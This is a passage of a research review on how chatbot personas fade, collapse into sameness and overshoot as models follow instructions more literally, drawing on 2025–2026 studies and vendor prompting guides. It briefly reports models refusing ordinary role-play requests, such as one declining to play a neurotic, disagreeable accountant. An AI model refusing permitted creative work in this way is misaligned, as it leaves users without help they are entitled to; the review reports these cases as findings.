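The mixture of speakers also suggests how a persona might fade. Suppose Dana and the default assistant are the only possible speakers, and the prompt makes Dana 20 times as likely. Each reply in the history is evidence about who is speaking. If the replies are a little bland, so that the assistant would be 1.3 times as likely as Dana to write each one, the odds in Dana's favor fall to 20/1.3¹², or about 0.86, after twelve replies, and the assistant becomes the more likely speaker. Replies that sound like Dana would raise the odds again. A persona should therefore fade when the conversation gives the model little chance to sound like the character, and hold when the conversation is about the character.

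*Persistent Personas?* compares these two situations. Seven models, from 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 up to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott. Each dialogue ran for more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99 per cent of the conversations in WildChat. In persona-directed dialogues, the user asked interview questions, such as what the character's favourite book was. In goal-oriented dialogues, the user made requests that people had sent to real chatbots, such as asking for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from before the first message to the end, and asked the model the same test questions at each point.

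The characters faded in both kinds of dialogue, but more in the goal-oriented ones, and the models went back to their default voice rather than simply becoming erratic. A judge model gave lower and lower ratings for the character's knowledge, style and consistency. On a personality test, each model's answers moved away from the character's traits and towards those it showed without a persona. After the full dialogues, the researchers also found 41 per cent fewer word patterns that distinguished replies with a persona from replies without one.

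The faster decline in goal-oriented dialogues fits the mixture picture, but the decline in persona-directed ones doesn't, because a hundred answers about the character's life should have strengthened the persona. The length of the conversation may be part of the cause. Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes their hypothesis that the system prompt receives a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. That would explain why the persona weakens. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) offers a different explanation, in which the character settles into whatever manner training has reinforced most, which would explain why the assistant takes over.

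The effect occurs even when users don't react to the model's replies. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) ran 100 fixed scripts of 100 user messages each on three models, with instructions to be sarcastic, instructions to be cold, or no instructions beyond the defaults. Both styles drifted back towards each model's default, so the cold persona became warmer. Dana's dryness is probably at risk for the same reason, because it is her trait least like a friendly assistant.

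In these two studies, the persona prompt stayed in place throughout. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines what happens when an agent loses its system-level persona while the conversation still contains it, and calls the outcome "latent identity reversion". A history full of Dana's replies may therefore not be enough to keep the model in character without the prompt.

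*Persistent Personas?* also found a trade-off between playing a character and following instructions. Models with a persona answered general requests less well than the same models without one, and in most rounds they also met fewer of IFBench's precise constraints. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash without a persona explained where Minnie Mouse lives in the cartoons, but as Juno MacGuff it refused to give out the address because Juno is not "some Disney character's personal assistant". In persona-directed dialogues, answers to general requests improved towards the level of the model without a persona as the character faded.

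This complicates the Alibaba claim, because a persona is itself an instruction. A model that slips from Dana into the assistant may serve the user's latest request better, but it follows the developer's standing request less closely. Blandness late in a long conversation can therefore come from following the system prompt too loosely, while a trait that recurs in every reply comes from following it too closely. A developer might repeat the persona to stop it fading, but that would probably make an overplayed one worse.

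How much a persona fades in ordinary use is less certain. The user in these dialogues asked questions from a prepared list, so they never responded to anything the character said. The characters also came from films and books, so the models had learned about them in training, whereas all their information about Dana is in her prompt.

### The drift inside the model

A user simulator is a model that plays the human side of a conversation, usually so that developers can test a chatbot without recruiting people. Simulating a user is a demanding test of a persona prompt because the user's role is the reverse of the assistant's. Simulators tend to be too cooperative, and *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause in the model's internal activity.

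They took 720 real conversations between users and chatbots and had a model, mainly Qwen 3.5 9B, reflect on each one twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. If h(d, user) and h(d, assistant) are the model's activations as it begins the two reflections on conversation d, the "user role vector" is

v = average over d of [h(d, user) − h(d, assistant)]

Both reflections concern the same conversation, so the subtraction largely removes the conversation's topic and leaves the difference in role. To check that the vector affects behaviour, the researchers added it to the model's activity while the model wrote requests, with no instruction to act as a user. A judge model rated how much the requests resembled a real user's on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding the vector raised the average rating from 1.51 to 3.76, and subtracting it lowered the average to 1.05.

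The researchers then measured the strength of this pattern while the model simulated users in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages. The pattern weakened as the conversations went on, whatever the prompt contained. Adding demographic details gave a slightly higher average than stating only the user's goal, but a sharper decline. This weakening looks like the persona fading, measured inside the model.

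The vector is only a loose guide to realism, however. Across 3,150 simulated conversations, its strength correlated with similarity to the real user at 0.43, or 0.31 after controlling for message length. A drop in strength doesn't prove that the simulator sounds less like its user. Detailed profiles of how a person writes lowered the strength, but in a separate tutoring test, adding profiles to the prompt raised similarity from 2.57 to 3.43 out of 5.

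In the tutoring test, the model played a confused student. Adding the user role vector at the highest steering strength made the student write more like a user, but it also exaggerated the student's confusion.

| Share of messages with | Real students | Simulator | Simulator, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 34% | 39% | 57% |
| A misunderstanding | 22% | 4% | 19% |
| A mistake | 10% | 13% | 25% |
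| A clarification question | 37% | 75% | 73% |

*Figures from Jeong and colleagues, rounded. A language model labelled the messages.*

Without steering, the simulated student asked for clarification twice as often as real students but rarely misunderstood anything. Like Dana, it played its role mainly by asking questions. Steering produced more of the other signs but left the questions almost unchanged.

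Steering also blurred the differences between individual users. When a judge ranked four versions of a conversation by how clearly they showed the assigned profile, the most strongly steered version came last in 38 to 39 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. Steering a model away from the assistant apparently doesn't move it towards any particular person. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which studies a similar internal direction, reports that a steered Gemma model occasionally took on human roles but mainly spoke in "a mystical, theatrical voice".

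Long conversations don't always pull a model back to the assistant persona. According to *Attractor States*, the work on the Assistant Axis found that models also drift away from their default character, particularly when users are vulnerable or the discussion turns to the conversation itself. Both will be common in conversations with a companion chatbot. The pull back to the assistant persona is probably strongest when the user keeps asking for the kind of help an assistant gives.

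### Many characters from one model

A company with many characters needs each one to keep its voice, and it also needs them to differ from one another. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it "persona collapse" when a model is given many different personas and the differences between them largely disappear from its output.

They created 1,144 personas from 26 attributes, such as age, country, hobbies and personality traits, and gave them to eight models. For each persona, the models answered a 44-item personality test, judged 131 moral dilemmas and wrote three self-introductions. They treated each set of test answers as a point in a 44-dimensional space and used three measures to compare the points with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

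Coverage is the share of the human points that have at least one simulated persona nearby, where "nearby" depends on how close that person's nearest human neighbours are. Uniformity shows whether the personas bunch together. The researchers picked random locations z and random personas x, measured the distance from each to the nearest (other) persona, and computed

H = Σ dist(z) / [Σ dist(z) + Σ dist(x)]

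H is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points. If the personas form tight clusters, they are close to each other but most random locations are far from any persona, so H approaches 1. Complexity estimates the number of independent ways in which neighbouring points differ.

People scored 0.57 on H, where higher scores mean more clustering, and 14.4 on complexity. Seven of the eight models were more clustered (0.65 to 0.91) and less complex (4.6 to 7.3). The exception was the role-play model MiniMax-M2-Her, whose answers were varied (complexity 22.3) but unlike people's, covering only 6 per cent of the human points. Adding more personas barely improved coverage or complexity.

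| Model | Coverage | Gap between "high" and "low" personas | Introductions sharing one opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 7.8 | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 4.2 | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 13.7 | 7.5% |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.1 | 20.5% |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 11.0 | 1.3% |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 1.1 | 2.1% |

*Selected results from Xiao and colleagues. The gap is in standard deviations, averaged over five personality traits. The last three models have extra training for role-play.*

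The gap column shows overplayed traits across a whole population. Among people, differences between groups on such traits are usually 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations, and psychologists call a difference of 2 "huge". Every model whose personas closely matched their assigned traits had a gap above 6. Part of this gap comes from the test itself, because the prompt stated a persona's level on each trait and the questionnaire then covered the same traits. A model that simply followed the prompt literally would give extreme answers. But a chatbot's persona prompt also states traits outright, so following it just as literally could make a character described as dry be dry in every reply.

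For the last column, the researchers took 500 self-introductions per model, replaced names and numbers with placeholders, and counted how many began with the same sentence. A fifth of CoSER-Llama-8B's introductions shared one opening. A low figure doesn't rule out a template. Llama 3.1 8B varied its first sentences and its characters' lives, but its introductions followed a fixed sequence of eleven parts, from a greeting through family, work, hardships and hobbies to a closing recap.

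Texts can also differ for reasons other than the character. Xiao and colleagues compared each persona's three introductions to estimate how much of the variation in features such as vocabulary and length came from the persona. The share was 51 per cent for Qwen3-4B, whose introductions were heavily templated, and only 17 per cent for MiniMax-M2-Her. Two introductions by the same MiniMax character differed almost as much as introductions by two different characters.

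Some unusual characters never appeared. For example, HER-32B refused to play a neurotic, disagreeable accountant, partly because that temperament might not suit "a stable accounting career".

The study cannot show that post-training causes persona collapse, because all eight models had already been post-trained. Further training on role-play didn't fix the problem. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on literary characters, had about a third of the original's coverage. The study also included no GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so its figures may not hold for the strongest systems.

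### What added detail contributes

If short personas lead to stock characters, a developer might try longer ones. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) tested this with 100 creative-writing tasks and 100 personas. Each persona had a detailed version, such as a PR manager "with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers", and a coarse one, such as "a PR manager".

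One measure was the compression ratio, which shows how much a standard program can shrink a text. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a lower ratio means more varied wording. For DeepSeek-V3, the ratio was 2.36 without a persona, 2.30 with coarse personas and 2.27 with detailed ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 2.77 to 2.71 with either kind. Limiting the length of the answer, without any persona, lowered the ratio about as much as personas did for DeepSeek-V3, to 2.29, and more than they did for Llama, to 2.57. Personas barely changed a measure of similarity in meaning, and they made DeepSeek's answers less varied in length.

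The researchers also examined prompts that language models had written in the voices of personas, which developers use as training data. Two such collections had compression ratios of 2.84 and 3.20, compared with 2.58 and 2.47 for two collections written by people, and they scored worse on all the other measures of variety too. The collections also differ in other ways, so the personas may not have caused the repetition, but they weren't enough to make the prompts as varied as those written by people.

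Added detail may still make a character more believable or give it more to talk about, and word counts don't measure either effect. But a page of biography is an unreliable way to get varied language, and Shin and colleagues' results suggest that the model may overuse each extra fact.

### Where personas do add variety

A mixture of personas worked much better in Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write short stories, phone slogans and alternative uses for everyday objects. If s is the average similarity between two answers to the same task, on a scale from 0 to 1, their measure of diversity is

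(1 − s_model) / (1 − s_people)

A score of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's. With an ordinary prompt, all nine combinations of model and task scored below 1. The researchers then used 32 personas, one for every combination of high and low on five personality traits. Diversity rose in every case except GPT-5.4 on the alternative uses task. For slogans, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.18 to about 0.93, and Claude's from 0.67 to 0.96.

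Kambhatla and colleagues probably found smaller effects than Azad and Baten largely because the studies were designed differently. Kambhatla and colleagues measured variety across answers to 100 different writing tasks, so much of the variety came from the tasks themselves. Azad and Baten compared answers to the same task. With an ordinary prompt, the model then stays close to a few common answers, and changing the persona can move it to others.

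However, each of these outputs was a single text, so the result doesn't measure variety across turns. If half of a product's characters ended every reply with a question and the other half never did, the replies would be evenly split across all users, but no user would see any variation.

*Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems* (Nakano, Komatani and Takeuchi, 2026) comes closer to testing this. In its simulated interviews, GPT-4o played people answering a chatbot's questions about travel or sweets, in Japanese, with 15 replies per conversation. The paper compares ten handwritten personas, each used ten times, with 100 personas that GPT-4o generated from those ten.

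The generated personas widened the range of content across conversations but hardly changed how varied the vocabulary was within each one. Across all the travel conversations, the number of different content words divided by the total rose from 0.106 to 0.122, and for sweets it rose from 0.109 to 0.133. Within a single conversation, the same kind of ratio for all words went from 0.373 to 0.384 for travel and from 0.444 to 0.437 for sweets.

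Making half the personas wordy and half concise had a larger effect. The standard deviation of reply length in the travel interviews rose from 7.0 words to 18.2. The source of that increase can be worked out, because the total variance is the variance between the groups plus the average variance within them. Wordy characters averaged 50.7 words per reply with a standard deviation of 13.9, and concise ones 21.3 with a standard deviation of 5.7. That gives

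14.7² + (13.9² + 5.7²)/2 ≈ 216 + 113 = 329

where 14.7 is half the distance between the two averages. About two thirds of the variance is therefore simply the difference between wordy and concise characters. Within each group, the standard deviation was about 27 per cent of the average length, hardly more than the 25 per cent for generated personas without the added trait. Even this overstates how much one character varied, because it includes differences between characters in the same group.

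Nakano and colleagues also noticed, when they read the conversations, that similar replies tended to follow one another, although the simulator's prompt prohibited consecutive replies of the same length. They left variation within a single conversation to future work.

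## Whether the effect grows as models follow instructions better

GPT-4o broke a rule against uniform reply lengths in the simulated interviews, so a model that followed instructions better would presumably have varied more. Wei and colleagues instead expect variety to fall as models follow instructions better. They could be wrong about that even if standing requests do make chatbots repetitive.

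### What a test would have to measure

A direct test would give one conversational prompt to many models, once with a request such as "be proactive" and once without it. If S is a measure of repetition from turn to turn, the damage that the request does to model m is

E(m) = S(m, with the request) − S(m, without it)

If Wei and colleagues are right, E(m) should rise with the model's score on a test of instruction-following. The subtraction is necessary because models also differ in how repetitive they are by default. S could be stickiness as Zhan and colleagues define it. Correcting it for how common each tactic is would be a mistake here, because a rise in the number of questions is part of the damage.

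Successive training stages of one model would make a fairer comparison than a mixture of products from different companies.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this, or even a correlation between instruction-following scores and variety across turns. In the closest result for a standing request, the same instruction to be brief shortened large models' answers far more than small models'. That fits the first half of the claim, that some models respond more strongly to the same words. But the answers were single replies to problems, so they don't show whether a conversation would become more uniform.

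### Faithful personas and varied ones

The closest evidence to a correlation comes from Xiao and colleagues, who measured how faithfully eight models played their assigned personalities. Their fidelity score is the rank correlation between the level of a trait in the prompt (low, neutral or high) and the persona's score on the personality test. Apart from a three-way tie, the models rank in the same order by fidelity as by the gap between "high" and "low" personas. Qwen3-32B is first on both, with a fidelity of 0.94, and MiniMax-M2-Her is last, with 0.41.

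Some of this agreement is mathematically expected, because a wider gap makes it easier for the scores to line up with the assigned levels. But as fidelity rises from 0.92 to 0.94, the gap grows from 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations, so the most faithful models exaggerate their traits well beyond what fidelity requires. This supports the idea that models that follow instructions better exaggerate their traits more.

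The evidence doesn't support the idea that models that follow instructions more faithfully are less varied. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between fidelity and coverage of the human range is 0.46, so the more faithful models covered slightly more of it. The correlation between fidelity and clustering is close to zero (−0.07). With only eight models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

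Comparisons within a model family are more informative because they hold the model's size constant. Further role-play training turned Llama 3.1 8B into CoSER-Llama-8B, which followed its personas less well and gave less varied answers. Fidelity fell from 0.92 to 0.80, the effective number of answer options used (out of five) fell from 3.36 to 1.36, and 83.7 per cent of the answers were the neutral "3". Similar training on Qwen3-32B barely changed fidelity (0.94 to 0.92) but cut the effective number of options from 3.23 to 2.35. HER-32B, which also had reinforcement learning, used an effective 3.58 options with a fidelity of 0.93. The range of answers evidently depends on something besides how well the model follows the persona.

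The sampling method can also change how much instruction-following a model loses as its variety increases. *XTC* (2026) tests a method that sometimes removes the most likely tokens when several are plausible, but leaves the choice alone when one token dominates. On a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B, a medium XTC setting and a temperature of 1.15 gave similar gains in the variety of word pairs, which measures only wording. The XTC setting lowered the IFEval score by 1.7 percentage points, while the higher temperature lowered it by 8.8. The paper's explanation is that the tokens most important for obeying an instruction usually have a probability above 90 per cent, so XTC leaves them alone, whereas a higher temperature makes every token less certain.

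### Why an old prompt overshoots

Several companies that sell models say that moving a prompt from one model to the next can cause problems like the one Wei and colleagues predict. OpenAI told developers that it had trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more literally than earlier models, which inferred more freely what people meant. It said existing prompts might need changes, partly because GPT-4.1 inferred fewer unstated rules. Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices*, written for models released in 2025, says customers might have to ask explicitly for the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier models.

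In both cases, a literal model does less than its predecessor because the prompt leaves something out. Emphatic rules can instead make a model do too much. Some developers wrote lines such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." because earlier Claude models used their tools too rarely. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more to the system prompt and may use those tools too often. It recommends plain wording such as "Use this tool when..."

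An invented example shows how this could happen to Dana. By default she ends 20 per cent of her replies with a question, and her developer wants 40 per cent. The developer strengthens the request until an older model reaches that rate. The final wording multiplies the odds of a question by 8/3. Suppose a newer model is twice as responsive, so that the same wording multiplies the odds by (8/3)². The odds rise from 0.25 to about 1.78, and Dana asks a question in 64 per cent of her replies.

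| Response to the same wording | Replies that ask a question | Two replies in a row differ in kind | Four questions in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 32% | 0.2% |
| As in the older model | 40% | 48% | 2.6% |
| Twice as strong | 64% | 46% | 17% |
| Three times as strong | 83% | 29% | 47% |

*An invented example in which every reply either asks a question or makes a remark, independently of the others.*

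As models follow instructions better, variety first rises and then falls. A model that ignores the request leaves Dana making remarks most of the time, and a moderately attentive one mixes remarks and questions. Wei and colleagues' claim holds only beyond that moderate level. The developer can also correct the overshoot by weakening the prompt. If the newer model is twice as responsive, wording with half the effect brings the rate back to 40 per cent. Because the overshoot depends on both the prompt and the model, a fair test would run twice, once with the same prompt for every model and once with a prompt adjusted to each. The first run would show what happens when developers upgrade without rewriting their prompts.

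A change in the model's defaults can cause the same overshoot even if the model follows instructions no better than before. If a newer model already asks questions in 40 per cent of its replies, the original wording also raises that share to 64 per cent, though its effect is unchanged. For example, Anthropic's general guide contains a long block of text telling Claude to avoid lists, bold type and other heavy formatting. Fable 5.1 already uses less formatting than earlier models, so Anthropic warns that such a block can suppress structure that the content needs. Similarly, Opus 5 checks its own work without being told to, and old instructions to verify everything can make it check too much. A developer who sees only the overshoot can't tell whether the model's defaults or its instruction-following has changed, which is another reason to run each model without the request.

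The most detailed case concerns programs that review code. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the model finds more bugs than its predecessors in Anthropic's internal tests, but a reviewing program built for an earlier model may at first report fewer with Opus 4.8. If the prompt says to "be conservative" or not to nitpick, Opus 4.8 may investigate just as thoroughly but leave out bugs it judges too minor. An earlier model would have reported more because it followed the instruction less closely. A curt companion such as Dana could fail in the same way. She might register the divorce but not respond to it because her developer asked for short messages.

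Anthropic suggests replacing words like "important" with a concrete threshold, such as any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour or a failed test. This removes the need to guess how conservative the developer wanted the model to be. There are fewer such thresholds in conversation, although "respond to any personal news before changing the subject" would be one.

OpenAI reports something similar for a later model in *Using GPT-5.5*, which describes the model as literal and thorough and warns that instructions carried over from older prompts can lead to "overly mechanical answers". Its sample persona includes the line "Stay concise without becoming curt." OpenAI evidently sees curtness as a risk of asking for brevity, more than a year after Wei and colleagues described that risk.

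These reports are useful because they come from the companies that trained the models and tested prompts on them. But the companies give few figures, and most of their examples involve tools, code or formatting. They also write for customers switching models who need to know what might break, so they pay less attention to cases where an old prompt worked equally well or better.

### Newer models that need fewer rules

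Better models can also make rigid rules unnecessary. When Anthropic cut most of Claude Code's system prompt, it dropped a rule that Claude should write no code comments by default and keep any comment to one short line. Anthropic knew the rule was wrong for some code, since a complex passage may need a longer explanation, but accepted this because older models often wrote incorrect comments. Under the new prompt, Claude should write code that "reads like the surrounding code", with the same density of comments.

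A model that obeys the old rule behaves the same way everywhere. Under the new rule, it writes few comments in one file and many in another, and the more closely it follows the rule, the more its behaviour varies. In conversation, the old rule would be like "always reply in two sentences", and the new one like "match the length and mood of the user's message". Whether better instruction-following reduces variety therefore depends partly on which kind of rule the developer writes, and only a model with good judgment can make much use of the second kind.

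Anthropic put the cut at more than 80 per cent, and an outside check roughly confirms this. *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, an article in the Product Compass newsletter, which captured the prompts Claude Code was sending, reports a cut of about 70 per cent for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. On Opus, the prompt shrank from 2,686 words to 830 with the memory feature on and to 514 with it off. The drop to 514 words is a cut of 81 per cent, so the two accounts may differ only in whether they count the memory instructions.

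The coding evaluations that Anthropic used to check the shorter prompt don't measure how a model talks, and passing them doesn't show that the old rules had been making Claude's work more uniform. Anthropic's prompt for its chat apps still corrects particular habits, so a model that can judge when code needs a comment apparently still needs to be told which words it overuses. *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026) gives the rule against "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" as a typical "hot fix", and notes that a chat prompt has to serve a very wide range of people and purposes.

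Comparisons between generations of models give conflicting results. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) finds older chat models strikingly "mode-collapsed" next to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The older models' replies seem more templated, with less variation in sentence and paragraph length and fewer sudden changes of direction. If newer models also follow instructions better, this is the opposite of what Wei and colleagues predict. But these are one experienced reader's impressions, and they concern models in general, not models given a persona prompt.

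Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, which measured the grammar of model-written news. They had models write opening paragraphs for New York Times stories from a headline and three words, then analysed every sentence with a formal grammar of English. Six models from 2023 used a wider range of grammatical constructions and word types than six newer ones, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, while the newspaper's writing hardly changed between the two periods. The newer models' sentences also varied less in length. Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer made up 32 to 33 per cent of the journalists' text and 35 to 39 per cent of the older models', but 1 to 4 per cent of the newer models'.

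However, the older models in this study were base models and the newer ones were assistants, so the difference probably reflects post-training more than age. Mistral 7B, which appears in both groups, went from 38 per cent short sentences as a base model to 4 per cent as an assistant. The prompts differed too, since the base models continued the text, while the assistants received instructions that included writing two or three sentences.

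Both accounts can be right. The "newer" models that Gude and colleagues tested date from 2024, so they are older than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Variety may have fallen when developers first turned base models into assistants, then partly recovered as the assistants got better at following instructions. If so, the result of any comparison would depend on which models it included.

The recovery, if it is real, may not help a character like Dana. nostalgebraist describes the newer personas as less templated but also less coherent. More sudden changes of direction could make a general assistant livelier, but they could also make it harder to believe that a companion is the same person from one message to the next.

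### Literal compliance and what the developer meant

Anthropic's guides for two of its models show that "better at following instructions" can mean opposite things. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 interprets instructions literally, particularly at low effort settings. It doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests that nobody made, so a developer who wants a format in every section has to specify every section. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, the guide for its successor, reports that instruction-following has improved so much that one brief instruction can replace a list of particular behaviours. To follow such a short instruction, a model has to work out what else it covers. Anthropic adds that Fable 5 tends to perform better when it knows the reason for a request, and that detailed instructions written for earlier models can make its output worse.

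Luz de Araujo's doctoral thesis, *Specification overfitting in NLP systems* (2025), distinguishes a requirement, which is what people want from a system, from a specification, which is the concrete objective they give it. "Specification overfitting" occurs when a system gets better at the specification but worse at the requirement behind it, at the wider task or at some other requirement. An extreme example is a traffic system that meets the goal "avoid accidents" by keeping every light red. Similarly, a Dana who asks a question in every reply meets the specification "be proactive" but fails the requirement of being an interesting companion to talk to.

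If "stronger" means more literal, Wei and colleagues' claim is plausible for a request that names or suggests a single move, especially if a developer has strengthened the wording for a less attentive model. But it is false for a request that explicitly asks for variation, such as the rule about reply lengths in the simulated interviews. Even "be proactive" may not lead a literal model to repeat itself, since a model that doesn't extend an instruction beyond its stated scope might take the initiative once and then stop.

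If "stronger" instead means better at inferring what the developer wanted, the claim nearly contradicts itself, because the developer wanted a varied conversation and a model that made it dull would be following the instruction badly. To avoid settling the question by definition, researchers could measure inference on unrelated tasks, such as ambiguous office requests, and check whether the models that do well there also produce more varied conversation when playing Dana. Success at one may not carry over to the other, since office requests rarely call for anecdotes.

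Existing scores don't separate the two senses cleanly. IFEval is mostly a literal test, because a program has to be able to check the result. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models can follow instructions that go against the habits they learned in training. A few reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked near the top on both tests, but most of the others ranked quite differently on the two. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct was fifth on IFEval and fifteenth on the inverse version. Models that don't reason before answering generally ranked lower on the inverse test. Ordering models by one score rather than the other could therefore change an analysis's conclusion. For Dana the inverse score may matter more, since accepting a remark about the quiet without offering help or asking for more goes against much of an assistant's training.

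Current models still break instructions that matter in conversation. *MultiVerse* (2026) tests AI agents on delegated tasks that involve software tools, and some of the tasks include instructions meant to steer models away from their default behaviour. In 30.6 per cent of the failed attempts, the agent completed the work and gave an acceptable final answer but violated an instruction. Agents most often violated instructions about what to say and how to format it, when to ask for clarification, and which procedures to follow. So a late-2026 model that asks an unnecessary question may be failing to follow its prompt.

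## How far prompting alone can go

Developers with a dull chatbot usually try a better prompt first, because it needs no training and little or no extra software. There is a strong case that this can be enough. In the best-known experiment, changing only the prompt led people to pick one model as the human more often than they picked the real person.

### Passing as human for five minutes

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used a three-party Turing test, in which an interrogator chats by text with a person and a machine at the same time and then says which one is the person. They later added a longer test and published the whole work as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). In the original experiments, 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers took turns as the interrogator and the person being judged, playing 1,023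 games of up to five minutes.

Jones and Bergen compared two prompts. The minimal one told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and included the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt added a character, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this character after trying five prompts on seven models.

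| Model | Minimal prompt, 5 minutes | Persona prompt, 5 minutes | Persona prompt, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 | not tested | not tested | 59% |

*How often interrogators picked the model as the human, from Jones and Bergen. Guessing would give 50 per cent.*

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 did not reliably beat ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that interrogators picked as the human 23 per cent of the time.

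The persona prompt is unusually specific about how often the character should do things. In the text Jones and Bergen published, the character asks questions back "but not every single response", uses slang but not "every other word", and mostly writes fewer than five words. Dana's prompt has no rule like the first one, and interrogators noticed when a witness kept asking questions back as she does. Verdicts they based on how a witness handled questions, with reasons such as "always asks question back", were among the most accurate. But the experiment compared whole prompts, so it can't show how much the rules about frequency contributed.

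### Why five minutes says little about the fortieth reply

The median conversation in the five-minute games had eight messages, about four of them from the model. At fewer than five words each, the model's messages came to about twenty words in total, and a habit is hard to notice in so little text.

A simple calculation shows how much length matters. Suppose people ask a question in 40 per cent of their replies and a bot does so in 80 per cent, each reply being independent. For an ideal judge who counts questions, each of the bot's replies multiplies the odds that it is a bot by

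(0.8/0.4)^0.8 × (0.2/0.6)^0.2 ≈ 1.40

on average (as a geometric mean). After four replies the odds are about 4 to 1, after eleven about 40 to 1, and after forty more than half a million to one. Real interrogators don't count like this, but a user who talks to the same character every evening has plenty of time to notice.

The longer test partly answers this objection. Jones and Bergen had 205 online workers play 396 games that lasted the full 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. Interrogators still couldn't reliably pick out the person when the machine was GPT-5 or Llama with the persona prompt, although they identified ELIZA 83 per cent of the time. Among online workers, Llama's score fell from 65 per cent in the short games to 56 per cent in the long ones, but chance could explain the drop. The longer test had no minimal-prompt condition, so it doesn't show whether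 the persona still made a difference.

Eleven replies are also too few to show whether a persona lasts. In the long dialogues described earlier, personas faded over more than 100 rounds, and Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more.

Other tests give mixed results. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people read group discussions, some of them written by models, and identified the human ones 61 per cent of the time. Longer discussions were not significantly easier to identify. Machines do much worse in speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that listeners judged the best system human 38 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for human speakers of English, though a synthetic voice can reveal a machine regardless of what it says. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) cites an experiment in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine out of ten sessions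 of about seven minutes, and it argues that tests should use longer conversations.

A chatbot can also pass as a person without being good company. A companion app that answered in four words, like a bored teenager, would be believable but would lose its users. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI. The Turing test shows that a prompt can remove the signs of an assistant for a dozen messages, but it doesn't measure whether the result is interesting to talk to.

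### Drawing one reply from several

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling as a remedy for typicality bias, and it works differently from a persona prompt, which changes whom the model imitates. The prompt asks the model for several possible replies, each with a probability, and the developer's program draws one to show to the user.

Suppose the user has just told Dana, "The quiet, I suppose", and the model returns this invented list:

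| Candidate reply | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| "I love that! Any plans for the rest of the day?" | 0.45 |
| "Quiet's underrated." | 0.25 |
| "I'd last ten seconds in that water." | 0.15 |
| "I suppose the house got quiet too, in a worse way." | 0.10 |
| "I talk to the ferns for the same reason." | 0.05 |

The program picks a random number between 0 and 1. A number up to 0.45 selects the first reply and one from 0.45 to 0.70 selects the second, so if the number is 0.62, Dana says, "Quiet's underrated." If the model would otherwise have asked a question 95 per cent of the time, the draw cuts that to 45 per cent. With similar lists at every turn, the chance of four questions in a row falls from 81 per cent to 4 per cent.

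A model that always tells the same joke can still write a varied list. Zhang and colleagues explain this by assuming the worst case, in which a model always gives the most typical response to any prompt. When the prompt asks for one joke, the response is always the same joke. When it asks for five, the response is always the same list, but the list contains five different jokes, and a random draw gives each a 20 per cent chance. When it also asks for each joke's probability, the draw can be weighted accordingly. If those probabilities match the base model's, the five jokes are drawn in the same proportions as the base model would produce them.

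The argument holds only if the stated probabilities are accurate, since any error in them carries over into the draw. The proof shows that a list with accurate probabilities could reproduce the base model's distribution, but it doesn't show that models produce such lists. Some evidence suggests that they come fairly close. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, the average probability it gave each state roughly matched how often that state appears in a large collection of training text. The method can also draw only from the list, so if a model writes the same five candidates every time, all of Dana's users get the same five replies.

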